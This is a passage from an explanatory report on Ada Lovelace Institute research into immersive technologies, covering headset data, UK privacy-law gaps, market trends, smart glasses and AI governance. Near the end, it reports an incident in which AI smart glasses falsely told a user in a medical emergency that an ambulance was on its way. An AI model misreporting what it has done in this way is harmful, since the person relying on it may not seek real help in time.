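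They also disagreed about the word "immersive". Some defined it by the user's experience, especially the feeling of being somewhere else. A few compared this to reading a book, but others objected that a book can't trick the body into sensing something that isn't there. Another group defined it by what the technology can do, such as processing data in real time so that the scene changes as the user moves. The authors left the disagreement unresolved and defined immersive technologies by their aim of changing how users perceive their surroundings, whether or not a product fully succeeds.

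The choice of definition could matter a good deal in regulation. One interviewee would not call Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, immersive, because it runs on a computer or tablet. A safety rule using that definition might protect a child who is harassed while wearing a headset but not one who is harassed on a tablet. The explainer's broader definition avoids this problem. The explainer also avoids calling the physical world the "real world", because an interviewee warned that this can make harassment in virtual worlds seem less serious.

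### What happens to a headset's data

When someone wearing a Meta Quest 3 headset waves to a friend in Horizon Worlds, Meta's virtual world, the headset's cameras and sensors track the wearer's head and hands and measure the room. Software works out the position of the upper body, and a rendering engine redraws the scene fast enough for the movement to look continuous. The wearer sees the result on the headset's display and hears the friend reply. When the wearer responds, the headset collects more data and the process repeats.

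The Vision Pro also tracks the wearer's eyes, and some wearables record heart rate. *Pokémon Go* can collect a player's email address and location but can't track their hands. A device worn on the body therefore tends to reveal more, and much of what it records, such as pupil size, is involuntary, unlike what people type.

The headset needs the data about the wave for only a moment. A company that keeps such data can use profiling software to infer a user's emotions from facial expressions and heart rate, preferences from the content they spend time on, or gender from their behaviour. It can add these guesses to the user's profile and use them to personalise content. It may also reuse the data for other purposes, such as training AI models. The authors describe this as a possibility for immersive products in general and don't accuse Meta of doing it with the Quest 3.

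A headset that infers gender might misgender or expose a trans wearer, a problem similar to one in Rincón's study of voice assistants, but the headset might do so without hearing the wearer speak.

### Gaps in UK regulation

Several areas of UK law apply to these products, depending on their use. A virtual world may fall under the Online Safety Act 2023, a headset for treating a health condition may count as a medical device, and smart glasses in a warehouse may raise questions of employment law. Data protection law matters in all these cases.

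Rincón and Perez say that regulators may need to decide how current guidance applies, or write new guidance, but they don't argue that existing law has failed. The possible gap they stress most concerns the collection and reuse of data, because many companies disclose little about either. Users who don't know that a company is training an AI model on their movements can hardly object to it.

Their second study, published in September 2025, identified a more specific gap in EU and UK privacy law. According to Gilbert + Tobin's summary, the authors warned that the special rules on biometric data may not protect some of the bodily data that headsets collect. A likely reason is that these rules mainly concern data that an organisation uses to identify someone. A company that tracked eye movements to measure interest in an advertisement could argue that it wasn't identifying anyone. Ordinary data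 protection law would usually still apply, but the extra safeguards might not.

Some public bodies were already discussing the risks. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Creative Catalyst Immersive Harms Report* (2025) describes an event on tackling harms in immersive settings, with representatives from Interpol and the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator.

### Why most people had not bought a headset

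The September study, *Key trends in the development and adoption of immersive technologies*, draws on the same project. The interviewers also asked about the technologies' history and the products on sale, which the explainer covered only briefly. The study is about 140 pages long and describes four trends: niche adoption, specialised uses across industries, integration with generative AI, and dominance by large technology companies.

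Headset adoption stayed niche even though the hardware had improved greatly. Nintendo's Virtual Boy, released in 1995, had a resolution of 384 by 224 pixels, while the 2024 Vision Pro has 3,800 by 3,000, or about 130 times as many pixels. But headsets can still be heavy and cause eyestrain or nausea. They also cut wearers off from the people around them, and few consumer applications are useful enough to justify switching from a phone or laptop. The Vision Pro's starting price of £3,499 is another barrier.

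Funding for immersive technology start-ups fell by more than half between 2022 and 2023, and many investors turned to generative AI. Microsoft, Disney and Walmart closed or shrank their virtual world teams in 2023. Sales of Meta's Quest headsets were 16% lower in November 2024 than a year earlier.

However, one month's sales are weak evidence of a lasting decline. The market research firm IDC found worldwide shipments of AR and VR headsets rose 18.1% in the year to the first quarter of 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s VR lead grows as market shifts to glasses*. Meta's share rose from 36.2% to 50.8% over the same period. Together, these figures imply Meta's shipments grew by about two-thirds. Even with this growth, the market was still small enough to call niche.

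### Where the technologies have been useful

The study found more success in specialised work. Before BMW built a factory in Debrecen, Hungary, its designers explored a "digital twin", a detailed virtual model of the building and its assembly lines, and changed the design. Gilbert + Tobin reports a 30% gain in efficiency, but designers can also study a digital twin on an ordinary screen, so the figure doesn't show how much immersion contributed. Siemens uses similar methods to test robotic equipment without building expensive prototypes.

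In surgery, mixed reality can lay a 3D view over the live video that surgeons follow, and virtual reality (VR) can help them plan operations and train students. An augmented reality app helps autistic children with social and emotional learning, and many participants in VR meetings found body language easier to read than on a video call. Seoul's city government built a virtual version of the mayor's office where residents could file complaints and pay taxes. These examples support the finding that the technologies have many uses, but don't show how common each use is.

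*Comprehensive Market Analysis*, part of a review of immersive products in healthcare, found that VR was the most used type and that few products used AR or MR. Most products were for training and education, and few were for diagnosis, monitoring or prevention, which are areas of pressure for the NHS. MR in the operating theatre may therefore show what is possible but not what most hospitals do.

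Some specialised uses could harm the people who have to wear the devices. For example, employers might use headset data to judge whether staff are productive or alert. According to the study, such judgements often rest on "contested or emerging scientific assumptions". A worker could lose a bonus because software mistook tiredness or illness for a lack of effort. Employees also have less freedom than consumers to take the headset off.

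### Generative AI and the power of large companies

Sixteen of the 26 interviewees discussed the connection between immersive technologies and AI. Many of the AI tools involved, such as software that recognises objects in a room, are older than current chatbots. Generative AI adds the ability to create scenes and sounds quickly, and to provide characters or assistants that users can talk to.

An assistant of this kind increases the privacy risk because it needs a lot of data to work and its conversational manner may encourage people to reveal more. For example, a wearer might mention a medical worry to the assistant while the headset is recording their heart rate. Either piece of information is sensitive, but together they could reveal much more.

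A few large companies control much of the data as well as the products. The September study put Meta's share of the AR and VR headset market at 70%, well above IDC's 50.8% for early 2025. The figures may cover different periods or products, but Meta leads in both. It also makes the Quest's operating system and runs Horizon Worlds, so a Quest user who dislikes Meta's terms can't avoid them by switching apps.

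Depending on one company is also risky because it may change its plans. Gilbert + Tobin writes that Meta has "reportedly" shut down its metaverse project after investing US$36 billion. This account is second-hand and doesn't establish which services Meta closed, but it fits the study's finding that virtual worlds had failed to attract a mass audience.

### What smart glasses changed in 2026

The market has since moved away from bulky headsets. Combined sales of AR, MR and VR devices grew 86% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, led by glasses, according to Computer Weekly's *XR market rewriting its own rules as smart glasses use surges* (2026). VR declined, which Computer Weekly's *Intelligent eyewear market sees opportunities* (2026) attributes to weak consumer demand, ageing products and few new ones.

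Rincón and Perez partly anticipated this. They expected cheaper, more convenient devices to widen the market, and Gilbert + Tobin gives Ray-Ban Meta glasses, at about US$800, as an example. Rincón and Perez's finding that adoption is niche still fits VR well, but it is becoming outdated for glasses.

How far out of date it is depends on what counts as immersive. The explainer's glossary lists Ray-Ban Meta glasses as smart glasses without a digital AR layer, but its main text counts them as immersive because wearers can ask an assistant about nearby objects and hear the answer. By that broad definition, immersive technology is growing fast, though much of the growth comes from glasses with a camera and a voice assistant. Under a narrower definition that excludes them, the old problem of persuading people to enter virtual environments remains.

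Glasses also make bystanders' privacy a more urgent concern. A VR user at home mostly exposes their own body and living room, but someone wearing camera glasses in a pub can record strangers who haven't agreed to it. Clegg (2026), in *Smart wearables challenge UK privacy laws through invisible surveillance*, describes smart glasses as a test of UK privacy law in schools and workplaces. Individual venues can ban them, but TechRadar's *Forget Wetherspoons* (the title refers to a British pub chain) argues that patchwork bans won't solve the problem.

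In November 2026, the Dutch privacy regulator advised people not to buy AI smart glasses at all. Barlow (2026) reported in *Don’t buy AI smart glasses, warns Dutch privacy watchdog* that one of its reasons was an incident in which a pair of glasses gave false information during a medical emergency that an ambulance was on its way. Better data rules would not prevent that kind of failure, which could delay a real call for help.

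### The missing impact assessment and other Ada work

According to the explainer, a third publication would assess the risks and benefits of immersive technologies and make recommendations for UK policymakers. It would draw on interviews, a literature review and deliberative workshops, with immersive social worlds and AR for warehouse employees as case studies. No published copy has been found, though one may exist, and no explanation for a delay or cancellation has been found either.

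Its absence leaves an important gap. The explainer, citing the Turing's impact assessment project HUDERIA, says that the severity and likelihood of harm depend on a product's design, its purpose, its setting and the people it affects. But it deals mainly with design and operation. The warehouse case could have shown how the other factors combine, such as whether glasses that direct a worker to the right aisle also let a manager time every step. The workshops could also have compared the experts' concerns with other people's.

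The September study inspired a workshop for 68 members of an educational technology community, according to Jisc's *Ethical use of Extended Reality* (2025). Jisc, a British organisation that supports technology in education, advised institutions to check how suppliers handle biometric data and to offer an equivalent alternative to students who don't want to wear a headset. This shows that educators found the study useful, but not that universities or colleges changed their practices.

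No other Ada publication under Rincón's name has been found from 2025 or 2026. Their Ada profile says they study whether responsible AI practices work, but it features only the explainer and the wider immersive technologies project. Ada published a report on AI governance, *Measuring Up*, in May 2026. Horton (2026), in *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*, attributes it to the institute without naming its authors, so there is no basis for crediting Rincón.

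*Measuring Up* examines whether AI governance measures achieve their aims, a question that Rincón's Turing work left open, and finds little evidence either way. Governments often check whether an organisation has published principles or completed a risk assessment, but pay less attention to whether the public is any safer. By that standard, a council that completed every exercise in the Turing workbooks would look successful even if its housing software still treated residents unfairly. *Measuring Up* recommends independent audits, shared measures of success and continued monitoring.
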